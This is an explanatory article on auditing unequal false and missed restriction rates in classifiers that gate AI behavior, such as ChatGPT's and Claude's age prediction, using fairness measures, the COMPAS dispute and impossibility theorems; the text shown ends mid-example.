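# Auditing unequal error rates in classifiers that decide which users get restricted AI behavior

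## What the classifiers decide and the two ways they err

AI companies use classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories using patterns in data, to decide which users get a model's full behavior and which get a restricted version. The restriction can be a teen mode, a refusal, an answer from a less capable model or a paused account. A *gate* is the classifier together with the rule that turns its output into full or restricted behavior. A gate can restrict users who should get full behavior, or give full behavior to users who should be restricted. These mistakes can fall more heavily on some groups than on others, such as people who work nights or write in a second language. An auditor has to measure those differences and then judge which ones the company should remove.

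In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, emailed a user to say that it had found "signals that your account was used by a child" and had paused access. Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude. The user described the problem in *Help with age verification* (2026), a thread on AppleVis, a site for blind and low-vision users of Apple devices. The age check that would have lifted the pause never recognized their face. The link to the check would expire on June 5, and the user expected to lose the account permanently then, with all its chats and stored memory. They had appealed and were waiting for an answer. If the user was an adult, Anthropic mistook them for a child and then offered a remedy that did not work for them.

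### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

An age gate typically works from a *score*, a number that rises with the estimated chance that the account holder is under 18, and a *threshold*, the cut-off at which the restriction applies. An adult whose score reaches the threshold suffers a *false restriction*. A minor whose score stays below it gets full behavior, which is a *missed restriction*. Here are both errors among 1,000 imaginary users, 100 of them minors:

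| | Gate restricts | Gate gives full behavior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 88 | 12 (missed restrictions) | 100 |
| Adults | 45 (false restrictions) | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 133 | 867 | 1,000 |

The *false restriction rate* is the share of entitled users whom the gate restricts, here 45 of 900 adults, or 5%. The *missed restriction rate* is the share of users who should be restricted but are not, here 12 of 100 minors, or 12%. The 5% is illustrative, while the 12% matches a figure that journalists reported for ChatGPT in early 2026. The two rates have different denominators, and a single "accuracy" figure combines them. This gate is right about 943 of the 1,000 users, but a gate that restricted nobody would be right about 900.

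Other writers call these errors false positives and false negatives, but which is which depends on whether a "positive" means an adult or a minor. *Understanding age assurance accuracy*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, avoids this ambiguity by using "false reject" for an adult turned away and "false accept" for a minor let through. An auditor who receives a company's "false positive rate" should first find out which error it measures.

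The table also depends on the *base rate*, the share of users to whom the restriction should apply. Here it is 10%. Of the 133 users whom the gate restricts, 88 are minors, so its *precision*, the share of restricted users who should be restricted, is 66%. In general, with base rate *b*, missed restriction rate *m* and false restriction rate *f*:

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

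Suppose the share of users who are minors drops to 2% and the two error rates stay the same. The gate now restricts about 18 minors and 49 adults, so nearly three in four of the people in teen mode are adults. That proportion rises because the classifier is screening more adults and fewer minors, even though it is as accurate on each group as before.

For ChatGPT, a reasonable first guess is that minors make up about 10% of users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* put the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, and OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. But many of those minors presumably gave their true age when they signed up, so OpenAI doesn't need a classifier to find them. Among accounts registered to adults, where prediction matters, the base rate must be lower, which also lowers precision. Base rates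 also differ between groups of users, which is one reason fairness measures conflict.

Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. The scores of minors and adults overlap because a 19-year-old student who asks for homework help at four in the afternoon can look much like a 17-year-old who does the same. A lower threshold restricts more of the minors with middling scores, but also more of the adults who share those scores. In the imaginary population, missed restrictions might fall from 12 to 5 while false restrictions rise from 45 to 120. Reducing both errors at once requires a classifier that separates minors from adults more accurately, through better signals or better training.

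Estimating age from a face illustrates this trade-off. Few 18-year-olds look 25, so a company that must keep out under-18s can let very few through by accepting only people whom the software judges to be 25 or older. As Educated Guesswork points out, this rule also turns away most adults under 25, by design. These errors mainly affect adults closest to the legal age and rarely affect a 50-year-old.

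### Three kinds of gate

Age prediction applies to a whole account, and the consequence of a mistake depends on the company. OpenAI moves users it takes to be under 18 into a teen version of ChatGPT, while Anthropic denies them access. Some of the age information Anthropic relies on comes from app stores, which laws in certain US states require to verify users' ages and pass them to developers. In *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, Anthropic tells adults whom a store has listed as under 18 to contact Apple or Google, because Anthropic cannot change the record. An auditor who examined only Anthropic's systems would not find the source of that error.

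Anthropic also looks for minors itself. *Youth protection*, from heise online, reported the company's plan to block accounts on suspicion, using what it called "subtle signs" of age. SQ Magazine reported that a revised policy lets Anthropic ask existing users for an age check when there are indications that they are under 18. The policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, allows checks "in certain circumstances" but does not specify them, as Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* noted. Users cannot tell from these descriptions which signals count.

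Google's YouTube also uses models to infer people's age from how they use the service, and Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* puts ChatGPT's age prediction in the same category. For some age-restricted content and features, Google asks users to verify their age, using options such as an ID or a credit card.

Misuse classifiers assess requests, whatever the user's age. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on both users' messages and the model's replies. When a classifier flags a request, a company can refuse it or send it to a less capable model, as happens with some cybersecurity questions. The entitled user here is someone with a legitimate purpose, such as a nurse asking about overdoses. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists repeated violations of its usage policy among the grounds for banning an account. If wrongly flagged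 requests count as violations, a group with a higher false restriction rate per request could also lose accounts at a higher rate.

Content filters examine the material itself, such as an uploaded image or a passage of generated text. Some use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Anthropic detected and reported 859 images of child sexual abuse this way between April 2024 and March 2025. Hash matching cannot catch new images, so developers add classifiers. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* mentions one product, Thorn's Safer, that combines hash matching with classifiers for new material and for signs of grooming. A match against a known image requires little judgment, but a classifier for new material relies on a score and a threshold, so it can make both kinds of error.

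One gate can determine which users are subject to another. ChatGPT's teen version has a stricter content filter that is on by default and that teens cannot turn off, so an adult whom OpenAI wrongly places in the teen version is exposed to the filter's mistakes as well as the age gate's.

### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI began the wider rollout of age prediction on January 20, 2026. Its current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, updated in November 2026, lists signals such as the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how and when they use the account, and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's January announcement, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), adds the user's stated age. OpenAI can class an account as a teen's even if its holder gave an adult date of birth at sign-up.

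None of these signals measures age. A nurse on night shifts has unusual hours, a teacher preparing lessons asks about eighth-grade algebra, and a person of any age who signed up last week has a new account. OpenAI has not published how much weight each signal gets or the score at which the restriction begins.

When the predicted age falls below 18, OpenAI automatically moves the account to a version it has called ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026. The account stays active, but ChatGPT limits graphic violence and gore, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. OpenAI also limits some features and shows no ads. An adult who uses ChatGPT for recipes may lose little, but a novelist drafting a violent scene through roleplay or an adult with questions about sex loses much more.

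OpenAI can move an account from the adult version to the teen version at a later date, and then sends the user an email and a prompt to verify their age. An adult can leave the teen version through a selfie or ID check by Persona, an outside company, after which OpenAI stops predicting that person's age. OpenAI does not show the verification option in the age settings of accounts it already classes as adult, so adults whom the system has judged correctly so far cannot use that menu to exempt themselves before it makes a mistake.

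Repeated prediction makes the false restriction rate harder to state than the table suggests. Suppose OpenAI ran the prediction monthly and each run wrongly flagged a random 1% of adults. Over a year, about 11% of adults would be flagged at least once. If the errors instead came from stable habits, such as working nights, the same 1% would be flagged every month. Educated Guesswork distinguishes random errors from deterministic ones, which tend to recur when a person retakes the same test. An auditor cannot tell from a single day's rate which kind of error is occurring, and OpenAI has not said how often it predicts.

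In January, OpenAI said that when it is unsure of a user's age or has too little information to judge, "we default to a safer experience." This policy accepts more false restrictions in exchange for fewer missed ones. The current help page does not repeat the statement, and neither does OpenAI's August announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The announcement describes automatic placement for anyone the system estimates to be under 18 but does not mention uncertain cases. OpenAI has not withdrawn the January statement in either place, but it would be a mistake to cite it as a description of how the system works in December.

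TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported in early 2026 that the feature had put "more than a few" adult subscribers in teen mode, and suggested that new accounts, late-night use and teen-relevant topics might be the cause. These complaints are consistent with a system that leans toward restriction, but they don't show what share of adults it misclassifies. The suggested causes are the reporter's inference from OpenAI's description.

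Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, reported the opposite problem in their October 2026 assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*. They posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days, during and after school hours. They talked about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school coursework, and some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI's system never moved an account into the teen version.

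This result casts doubt on the claim that OpenAI defaults to caution, but it doesn't measure the missed restriction rate. If the system missed a random 12% of minors, the chance of its missing even three independent accounts in a row would be under 0.2%, so chance alone is a very unlikely explanation. Seven days may be too short for the system to revise a prediction. Or the testers, if they were adults, may have typed and kept hours like adults, in which case the system was right to leave them in the adult version. The test does show that explicitly stating an age of 13 was not enough to trigger the restriction on these accounts.

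### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

The only public figure for ChatGPT's age errors comes from press reports. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, as Keegan recounted in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder gave the figure as roughly 12% "at times", which suggests that it varied. With 100 million underage users a week, a 12% error rate would put 12 million minors in the adult version, though the true number would be smaller if some minors gave their real age.

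The 12% is probably a missed restriction rate, but neither account explains how OpenAI established the true ages of the people in its test or what threshold it used. The figure is also little help in judging the classifier without the other error rate. A gate that ignored every signal and restricted a random 88% of users would also miss 12% of minors, while wrongly restricting 88% of adults.

OpenAI promised in January to share updates on its progress, and in August to "measure and publish what we are learning". It has since added evaluations for users under 18 to its system cards, the documents that accompany its models. Those evaluations cover how the models answer sensitive questions, in areas such as self-harm and eating disorders, once teen standards apply, but not how often OpenAI applies those standards to the wrong people. Neither announcement gives a false restriction rate, a missed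 restriction rate or a breakdown of either by group, and on its help page OpenAI says only that age prediction "is not perfect". When the teen version launched, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that outsiders did not know how well OpenAI detected teens who gave a false age. The institute's October assessment, which OpenAI reviewed for factual errors before publication, contains no rate from the company either.

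The false restriction rate is important, even though the headlines leave it out. Perhaps 900 million adults use ChatGPT each week, so if the system assesses them all, each percentage point in that rate means about nine million adults wrongly restricted.

Companies sometimes publish figures for both kinds of error. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of test requests involving clear risk and refused 0.075% of benign ones. These figures measure the model's own answers to test prompts, not how often Anthropic's age gate misclassifies people. Even at a refusal rate of 0.075%, a user who sent 1,000 such benign requests would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one wrongful refusal, if the errors were independent. An overall rate also doesn't show whether refusals are more common for the way some people write.

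### What an average can hide

A published average for ChatGPT would not show whether error rates differ between groups. Suppose that 90 of the 900 adults in the table work night shifts. If the gate restricts 18 of them and 27 of the other 810, the total is 45 and the overall false restriction rate is 5%, as before. But the rate is 20% for shift workers and 3.3% for everyone else. OpenAI could truthfully report 5% whether or not this gap existed. Smaller groups affect the average less, so an overall figure may be least informative about the groups most at risk from a gate.

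Changing the threshold can also widen the gap. Suppose the company lowers the threshold to catch more minors, and total false restrictions rise to 120. If many shift workers had scores just under the old threshold, they might account for 36 of the 120, and their rate would double to 40%. The company would see its overall rate rise from 5% to about 13%.

The same holds for missed restrictions. Rules that New York has proposed under its SAFE for Kids Act, as listed by Educated Guesswork, would allow an age check to wrongly accept at most 1% of children aged 8 to 13, 2% of those aged 14 or 15, 8% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds. An average of 12% across all minors could come from an age check that fails mainly on 17-year-olds, or from one that lets through large numbers of 13-year-olds. An auditor can tell these apart only with the counts behind the table for each group, at the threshold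 the company uses.

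## The fairness measures and why they conflict

An auditor who knows how many minors and adults the gate restricted in each group can compare the groups on several measures, each reflecting something a user could reasonably expect of the gate. But when one group has a larger share of minors than another, an imperfect gate cannot treat the groups equally on all of these measures. A company can then correctly report that its gate treats the groups equally on one measure, while a critic correctly reports unequal treatment on another.

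### Six measures

In the formulas below, *Y* = 1 means the rule targets the user, for example because the user is a minor, and *Y* = 0 means the user is entitled to full behavior. *R* = 1 means the gate restricts the user, and *R* = 0 means it does not. *S* is the user's score, and *G* is the user's group. Pr is probability, so the false restriction rate of group *a* is Pr(*R* = 1 given *Y* = 0, *G* = *a*). A gate satisfies a measure when the quantity in the middle column is the same for every group.

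| Measure | Quantity that must match | What it promises a user |
|---|---|---|
| Equal restriction rates (demographic parity) | Pr(*R* = 1 given *G*) | The gate restricts the same share of your group as of any other. |
| Equal false restriction rates | Pr(*R* = 1 given *Y* = 0, *G*) | If you are an adult, your group does not affect your chance of landing in teen mode. |
| Equal missed restriction rates (one meaning of "equal opportunity") | Pr(*R* = 0 given *Y* = 1, *G*) | If you are a minor, the gate is as likely to catch you as a minor in any other group. |
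| Equalized odds | Both of the previous two | Your true age affects your chance of restriction, but your group adds nothing to it. |
| Equal precision (predictive parity) | Pr(*Y* = 1 given *R* = 1, *G*) | A restriction is as likely to be correct in your group as in any other. |
| Calibration | Pr(*Y* = 1 given *S* = *s*, *G*), which must equal *s* | A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being a minor, whatever your group. |

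Auditors can misapply "equal opportunity" because its formula depends on which outcome is coded as 1. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the measure as a weaker version of equalized odds that protects only people with the "advantaged" outcome, such as borrowers who will repay a loan. For a gate, those people are the entitled users, so equal opportunity in the original sense means equal false restriction rates. The paper codes the advantaged outcome as 1, so an auditor who codes minors as 1, as in the table, and copies the formula will equalize missed restriction rates instead. When a company reports that its gate satisfies equal opportunity, an auditor may need to ask which of the two rates it compared.

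Demographic parity differs from the other measures because a gate that made no mistakes could fail it. If 20% of one group and 5% of another are minors, a perfect gate restricts 20% and 5%. To restrict 20% of both, it would have to put 15 adults out of every 100 users in the second group into teen mode. As Hardt and colleagues point out, the measure would also allow a company to choose which users to restrict carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it restricted the same percentage of each. Its advantage is that an auditor can compute it without knowing anyone's true age.

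A classifier can be calibrated in every group and still have different precision across groups. Suppose it gives every restricted user a score of either 0.6 or 0.9, and in each group 60% of users with the lower score and 90% of those with the higher score are minors. If 30 of 100 restricted users in one group have the lower score and 70 have the higher, about 81 are minors. If 70 of 100 in another group have the lower score and 30 have the higher, about 69 are minors. Precision is therefore about 81% in the first group and 69% in the second.

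### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between these measures became widely known through COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the news organization ProPublica, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the two years after they were scored. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The opposite error was more common among white defendants, with 48% of white reoffenders rated as low risk, compared with 28% of black reoffenders.

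Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the score was about equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica's own counts support this, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants rated higher risk reoffended. ProPublica answered that the score looks very different to the defendants it wrongly classifies than to the judges who use it. If COMPAS decided which users to restrict, ProPublica would be objecting that the rates of false and missed restrictions differed between groups, and Northpointe would be defending the score because its precision was roughly equal.

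### How base rates tie the measures together

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' figures were bound to diverge. Precision depends on the share of restricted users who are adults restricted by mistake, while the false restriction rate is the share of all adults who are restricted by mistake. Groups with different shares of adults can therefore have the same precision but different false restriction rates.

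The derivation takes two steps. In a group with base rate *b*, missed restriction rate *m* and false restriction rate *f*, the gate rightly restricts a share *b*(1 − *m*) of all users and wrongly restricts a share (1 − *b*)*f*. Precision fixes the ratio of wrongful restrictions to correct ones. At 80% precision, for instance, there is one wrongful restriction for every four correct ones. In general:

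(1 − *b*)*f* / [*b*(1 − *m*)] = (1 − precision) / precision

Solving for *f* gives Chouldechova's identity:

false restriction rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − missed restriction rate)

The factor *b*/(1 − *b*) is the number of minors per adult. If two groups have the same precision and missed restriction rate, the other factors are equal, so the group with more minors per adult must have the higher false restriction rate.

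The table compares two gates in two hypothetical countries with 1,000 users each. Minors make up 20% of users in the younger country and 5% in the older one. Both gates miss 12% of minors in each country. Gate 1 has equal precision across the two countries, and Gate 2 has equal false restriction rates.

| | Gate 1, younger country | Gate 1, older country | Gate 2, younger country | Gate 2, older country |
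|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 200 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Minors restricted | 176 | 44 | 176 | 44 |
| Adults restricted | 44 | 11 | 16 | 19 |
| False restriction rate | 5.5% | 1.2% | 2% | 2% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 92% | 70% |

Under Gate 1, an adult in the younger country is nearly five times as likely to be put in teen mode as an adult in the older one. The gate catches the same share of minors in both countries, and its precision (the share of restricted users who are minors) is also the same. But it restricts four times as many minors in the younger country, so it also restricts four times as many adults, from a smaller adult population.

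Gate 2 gives adults in both countries the same 2% risk of being wrongly put in teen mode, but its precision differs. In the country with older users, 30% of the people in teen mode are adults, compared with 8% in the country with younger users. If the company sends every restricted user the same email, the email will be wrong far more often in the country with older users.

A company could also require 80% precision in both countries and lower the younger country's false restriction rate to the older country's 1.2%. The missed restriction rates would then have to differ. The gate could restrict only about 9 adults in the younger country, and at 80% precision that means restricting only about 37 minors. Adults in both countries would be wrongly restricted at the same rate, but the gate would miss roughly 163 of the younger country's 200 minors.

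An auditor can also use the identity to split a measured gap into factors. COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk at 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and this difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also correctly flagged a larger share of black reoffenders, which contributes 1.38, while its slightly higher precision for black defendants contributes 0.85. The three factors multiply to 1.91. Differing base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable at equal precision, but they didn't require a gap as large as the one ProPublica found. The split doesn't identify causes, because moving a threshold changes both precision and the share of reoffenders missed.

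ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* describes how Chouldechova tried the other choice on the same data, reinterpreting the scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants, so the gap grew from four points to ten, as expected from the identity.

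Precision also depends on who is in the sample. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its dataset had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorted precision but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. Companies that test age gates can have the same problem. The precision of the first section's example gate would rise from 66% to about 95% in a test sample that was half minors.

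### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to decisions at a particular threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves. Its three conditions are calibration within each group, balance for the negative class, and balance for the positive class. Balance for the negative class requires entitled users to have the same average score in every group, and balance for the positive class requires the same of users who should be restricted. These two balance conditions are the score versions of equal false restriction rates and equal missed restriction rates.

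The theorem states that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of adults and *y* the average score of minors. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of minors in it, since ten users with a score of 0.7 must include seven minors. Per user, this means

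(1 − *b*)*x* + *b* *y* = *b*, or *x* = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *y*)

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. In the younger country *x* must be 0.25 × (1 − *y*), and in the older country about 0.053 × (1 − *y*). Both can hold only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, so every minor scores 1 and every adult 0. Any less accurate score must fail at least one of the fairness conditions. If minors average 0.7 in both countries, for example, adults average 0.075 in the younger country and 0.016 in the older.

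Neither exception helps much with an age gate. Perfect prediction is not achievable because the scores of minors and adults overlap. Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but they do not make a gate fair. Kleinberg and colleagues demonstrate this compatibility with a score that assigns everyone the same number, which is useless for telling minors from adults. A real classifier could still perform much worse on second-language writers than on native speakers, even if both groups had the same share of minors. If an auditor finds unequal error rates when base rates are equal, the theorem does not explain them.

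The result holds for any method of producing the scores. *What Should We Do When Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024) explains that it also applies to human decision-makers, so replacing the classifier with human reviewers would not avoid the conflict.

Demographic parity also conflicts with the other measures. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) sorts fairness criteria for scores into three families, which correspond to demographic parity, equalized odds and a loose form of calibration. When base rates differ, no informative score, short of a perfect one, can satisfy criteria from two of the families at once. Demographic parity and equalized odds, for example, conflict when one country has a larger share of minors. If the gate restricts 88% of minors and 2% of adults in both countries, it will restrict a larger share of users in that country. With equal error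 rates in both countries, the overall shares can match only if the gate restricts minors and adults at the same rate, which would mean it isn't detecting age.

Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that passing any finite list of such tests cannot certify a model as fair, because whenever the groups' data differ, some further criterion fails. This is a reason not to treat the six measures as a certificate. But they count any difference between the groups' data as a potential violation, even a harmless one, such as two groups chatting at different hours when this has no effect on the gate's decisions, so an auditor still has to decide which differences matter.

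### What near-equality allows

The theorem concerns exact equality, which few auditors would demand. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. Suppose all three conditions hold to within a relative error ε. Then either the base rates differ by no more than *f*(ε), or the score is nearly perfect, with minors averaging at least 1 − *f*(ε). Here *f* is a function (not the false restriction rate):

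*f*(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

With ε = 1%, *f*(ε) is about 0.105. The two countries' base rates differ by 0.15, so minors' scores would have to average at least 0.895, which is very demanding. With ε = 5%, *f*(ε) rises to about 0.32 and the theorem no longer constrains these countries. Near-equality can still be hard to achieve, because the bound is loose. If a calibrated score is less than perfectly accurate and minors have the same average score in both countries, adults in the younger country average 4.75 times the score of adults in the older one.

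Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They argue that practitioners may accept gaps of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points between groups. With these small tolerances, they found many possible models that roughly equalized precision and both error rates, even when base rates differed moderately. Experiments on five real datasets supported the analysis.

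Whether that is good news depends on how large the gate's error rates are. Gate 1 would pass a five-point test on all three measures, since its false restriction rates of 5.5% and 1.2% are only 4.3 points apart, yet adults in one country are nearly five times as likely to be wrongly restricted as adults in the other. Better accuracy narrows the difference between the rates but not necessarily their ratio. If Gate 1's precision rose to 95% in both countries and it still missed 12% of minors, the false restriction rates would fall to about 1.2% and 0.24%. The difference would shrink to less than one point, but the ratio would still be 4.75. An auditor should report both the difference and the ratio, because a company that quotes only the difference can make a rare error look evenly spread.

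Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show how much total inequality a given level of accuracy leaves. They assume that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. A weighted sum of the gaps in calibration and in average scores then equals

mean squared error × [Pr(*G* = *a* given *Y* = 1) − Pr(*G* = *a* given *Y* = 0)]

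Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the truth. The bracket measures how unevenly minors and adults are distributed between the groups. In the example, 80% of minors but only 46% of adults live in the younger country, so the bracket is about 0.34. The company can't change that number, but halving the mean squared error would halve the total. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only trade one kind of gap for another. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments on COMPAS and other datasets, many fairness methods made this trade, and those that reduced accuracy also tended to increase the total. Gaps in opposite directions cancel, so a small total can hide two large gaps.

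### Moving the conflict to another stage

A company can also apply one fairness measure to the score and another to the decision. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar that, under certain conditions, a score can be calibrated in every group while the decisions based on it have equal error rates. This combination avoids the conflict in the theorem for scores, and it suits a company that wants a meaningful score for internal use and equal treatment of the adults it judges. Chouldechova's identity still applies to the decisions, so precision must differ between groups if their error rates are equal but their base rates are not. If the company instead requires calibrated scores and measures error rates on the scores themselves, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues show in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) that it can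 equalize only one error rate, and that doing so requires ignoring what it knows about some randomly chosen users.

In a model by Jung and colleagues, which the same 2026 paper summarizes, people take the rule into account when deciding whether to comply. The rule that gets the most compliance also equalizes error rates, provided the signals look alike across groups. This result might be relevant to a misuse gate, whose users can choose what to request, but it has little bearing on an age gate because people cannot change their age in response to the rule.

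Raghavan describes classifiers that pass some cases to a human and classify only the rest. If the remaining cases have equal base rates across groups, all the criteria can hold among them. An age gate could defer a case by asking the user for a selfie or an ID before applying any restriction. The automatic decisions might then satisfy every measure in the table, even if one group received far more requests for ID than another. An auditor would have to count those requests and the adults who fail the check, along with the gate's own errors.

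## Which error rates should be equal

An imperfect age gate cannot satisfy every fairness measure when groups differ in their share of minors, so someone has to decide which measure takes priority. Philosophers, lawyers and statisticians have argued about this choice for a decade, mostly in the context of courts and banks. Two imaginary age gates can help test their arguments. The first moves suspected minors into a teen mode, which an adult can leave by taking a selfie. The second pauses their accounts, and an adult who fails to overturn the pause within a month loses all the work stored there.

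### Equal errors for people with equal claims

The simplest argument for equal false restriction rates is that all adults have the same claim to full behavior. A second-language writer and a native speaker who are both 40 should run the same risk of being put in teen mode. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equalized odds, add that requiring equal error rates changes a company's incentives. When a classifier predicts poorly for a group, the group's members usually bear the burden of the mistakes. A company that must equalize error rates can no longer leave that burden with them, so it has a reason to collect better data about the group.

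This works well for a bank, which loses money if it approves more loans in a group it understands poorly. A company with an age gate has an easier option, which is to raise the threshold for second-language writers. That wrongly restricts fewer adults but misses more minors, and those minors suffer most of the harm. A rule that equalizes only false restrictions allows this, but equalized odds prevents it by also requiring equal missed restriction rates.

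*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) defends error rates on other grounds. Hellman argues that precision helps a decision-maker judge what to believe, but the right action also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In one example, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house, because untreated rabies is fatal, even though the doctor thinks infection is very unlikely. In another, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John of a crime but hold him liable in a civil suit. Similarly, a 30% chance that an account belongs to a minor might justify teen mode but not a pause that destroys the user's work.

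Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the two error rates across groups. Airport screeners accept many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person. Using the airport's ratio for one group of defendants and the court's for another would treat them unequally. In the first section's example, the gate wrongly restricted 20% of adults who worked night shifts and 3.3% of other adults. If it misses 12% of minors in both groups, the ratio of wrongful restrictions to misses is about 1.7 for night workers and 0.28 for everyone else, as though the company cared less about wrongly restricting night workers.

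The ratio can mislead, as Hellman acknowledges, because it also depends on how much evidence there is against each group's members. She treats a gap as grounds for suspicion, which obliges the decision-maker to check the data and ask whether the system is compounding an earlier injustice. For example, a war may have cut short a refugee's schooling, and a classifier may then associate the refugee's simple writing with youth. Equal ratios can also hide unequal error rates. A gate with error rates of 5% and 12% in one group and 10% and 24% in another has the same ratio in both, although the second group's rates are twice as high, so an auditor should report the rates themselves.

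### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, reject equal error rates as a goal. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying the same threshold to everyone. The threshold comes from the costs of the errors. Let *F* be the cost of a false restriction, *M* the cost of a missed one and *p* the probability that the user is a minor. Restricting the user does less expected harm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, so the threshold is

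*F* / (*F* + *M*)

The table applies this formula to the two gates, using invented costs.

| Gate | *F* | *M* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teen mode, and the selfie works | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Teen mode, and the selfie fails | 6 | 9 | 0.40 |
| Pause, and the adult loses the work | 36 | 9 | 0.80 |
| Pause, but an appeal restores the work | 6 | 9 | 0.40 |
| Pause with lost work, but a missed minor faces grave harm | 36 | 84 | 0.30 |

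With the same classifier, the company can justify restricting a user at a score of 0.10 under one gate but only at 0.80 under the other. Preserving people's work makes the pause reversible and halves its threshold, so the company can catch more minors. Restriction can also harm the minors it is meant to protect. If a 16-year-old loses coursework in the pause, the company should subtract that loss from *M*, which raises the threshold.

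A common threshold generally produces unequal error rates, even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a gate restricts users whose estimated probability of being a minor is above 0.40, and every user scores either 0.60 or 0.01. In a college town, 1,000 of 10,000 users have the higher score, compared with 200 of 10,000 in a farming town. The gate wrongly restricts 400 of the college town's 9,310 adults, or 4.3%, and 80 of the farming town's 9,782 adults, or 0.8%, even though it treats people with the same score identically. To match the college town's rate, the company would have to restrict about 340 more adults in the farming town, all from the group of users who are 99% likely to be adults.

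Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. Whether a company applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats people at the margin, whose scores are right at the threshold. An error rate also includes people far from the threshold, so it also depends on how risk is distributed within the group. A higher false restriction rate may mean that the company is stricter with a group, or just that more of the group's members have high scores.

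They illustrate the harm of forcing the rates to match with the Broward County data from the COMPAS dispute. Suppose a court should detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. The least harmful way to equalize false positive rates would set the threshold at 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. The court would then detain some white defendants whose risk was too low to justify it and release some black defendants whose risk was high enough, endangering potential victims in their communities. A later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* makes a similar point about college admissions, where several popular fairness criteria would produce a class both less diverse and less academically prepared than the college could otherwise admit.

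Making predictions worse can equalize error rates. When Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk scores of black defendants, the two groups' false positive rates became equal only once the blurred scores were barely better than chance. A court using those scores would have chosen which black defendants to detain mostly by chance. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, a 2019 paper, proves that, within a margin, a more accurate classifier makes decisions closer to those produced by applying a single threshold to everyone's true risk.

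### Filbert's complaint

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. His example is a teacher who grades two sections of a course by the same rubric. One section has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the other has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first section, two of them wrong, and 20 in the second, four of them wrong, so 80% of the Bs are correct in both. But the false positive rate, which here is the share of students who deserved an A and got a B, is 10% in the first section and 40% in the second.

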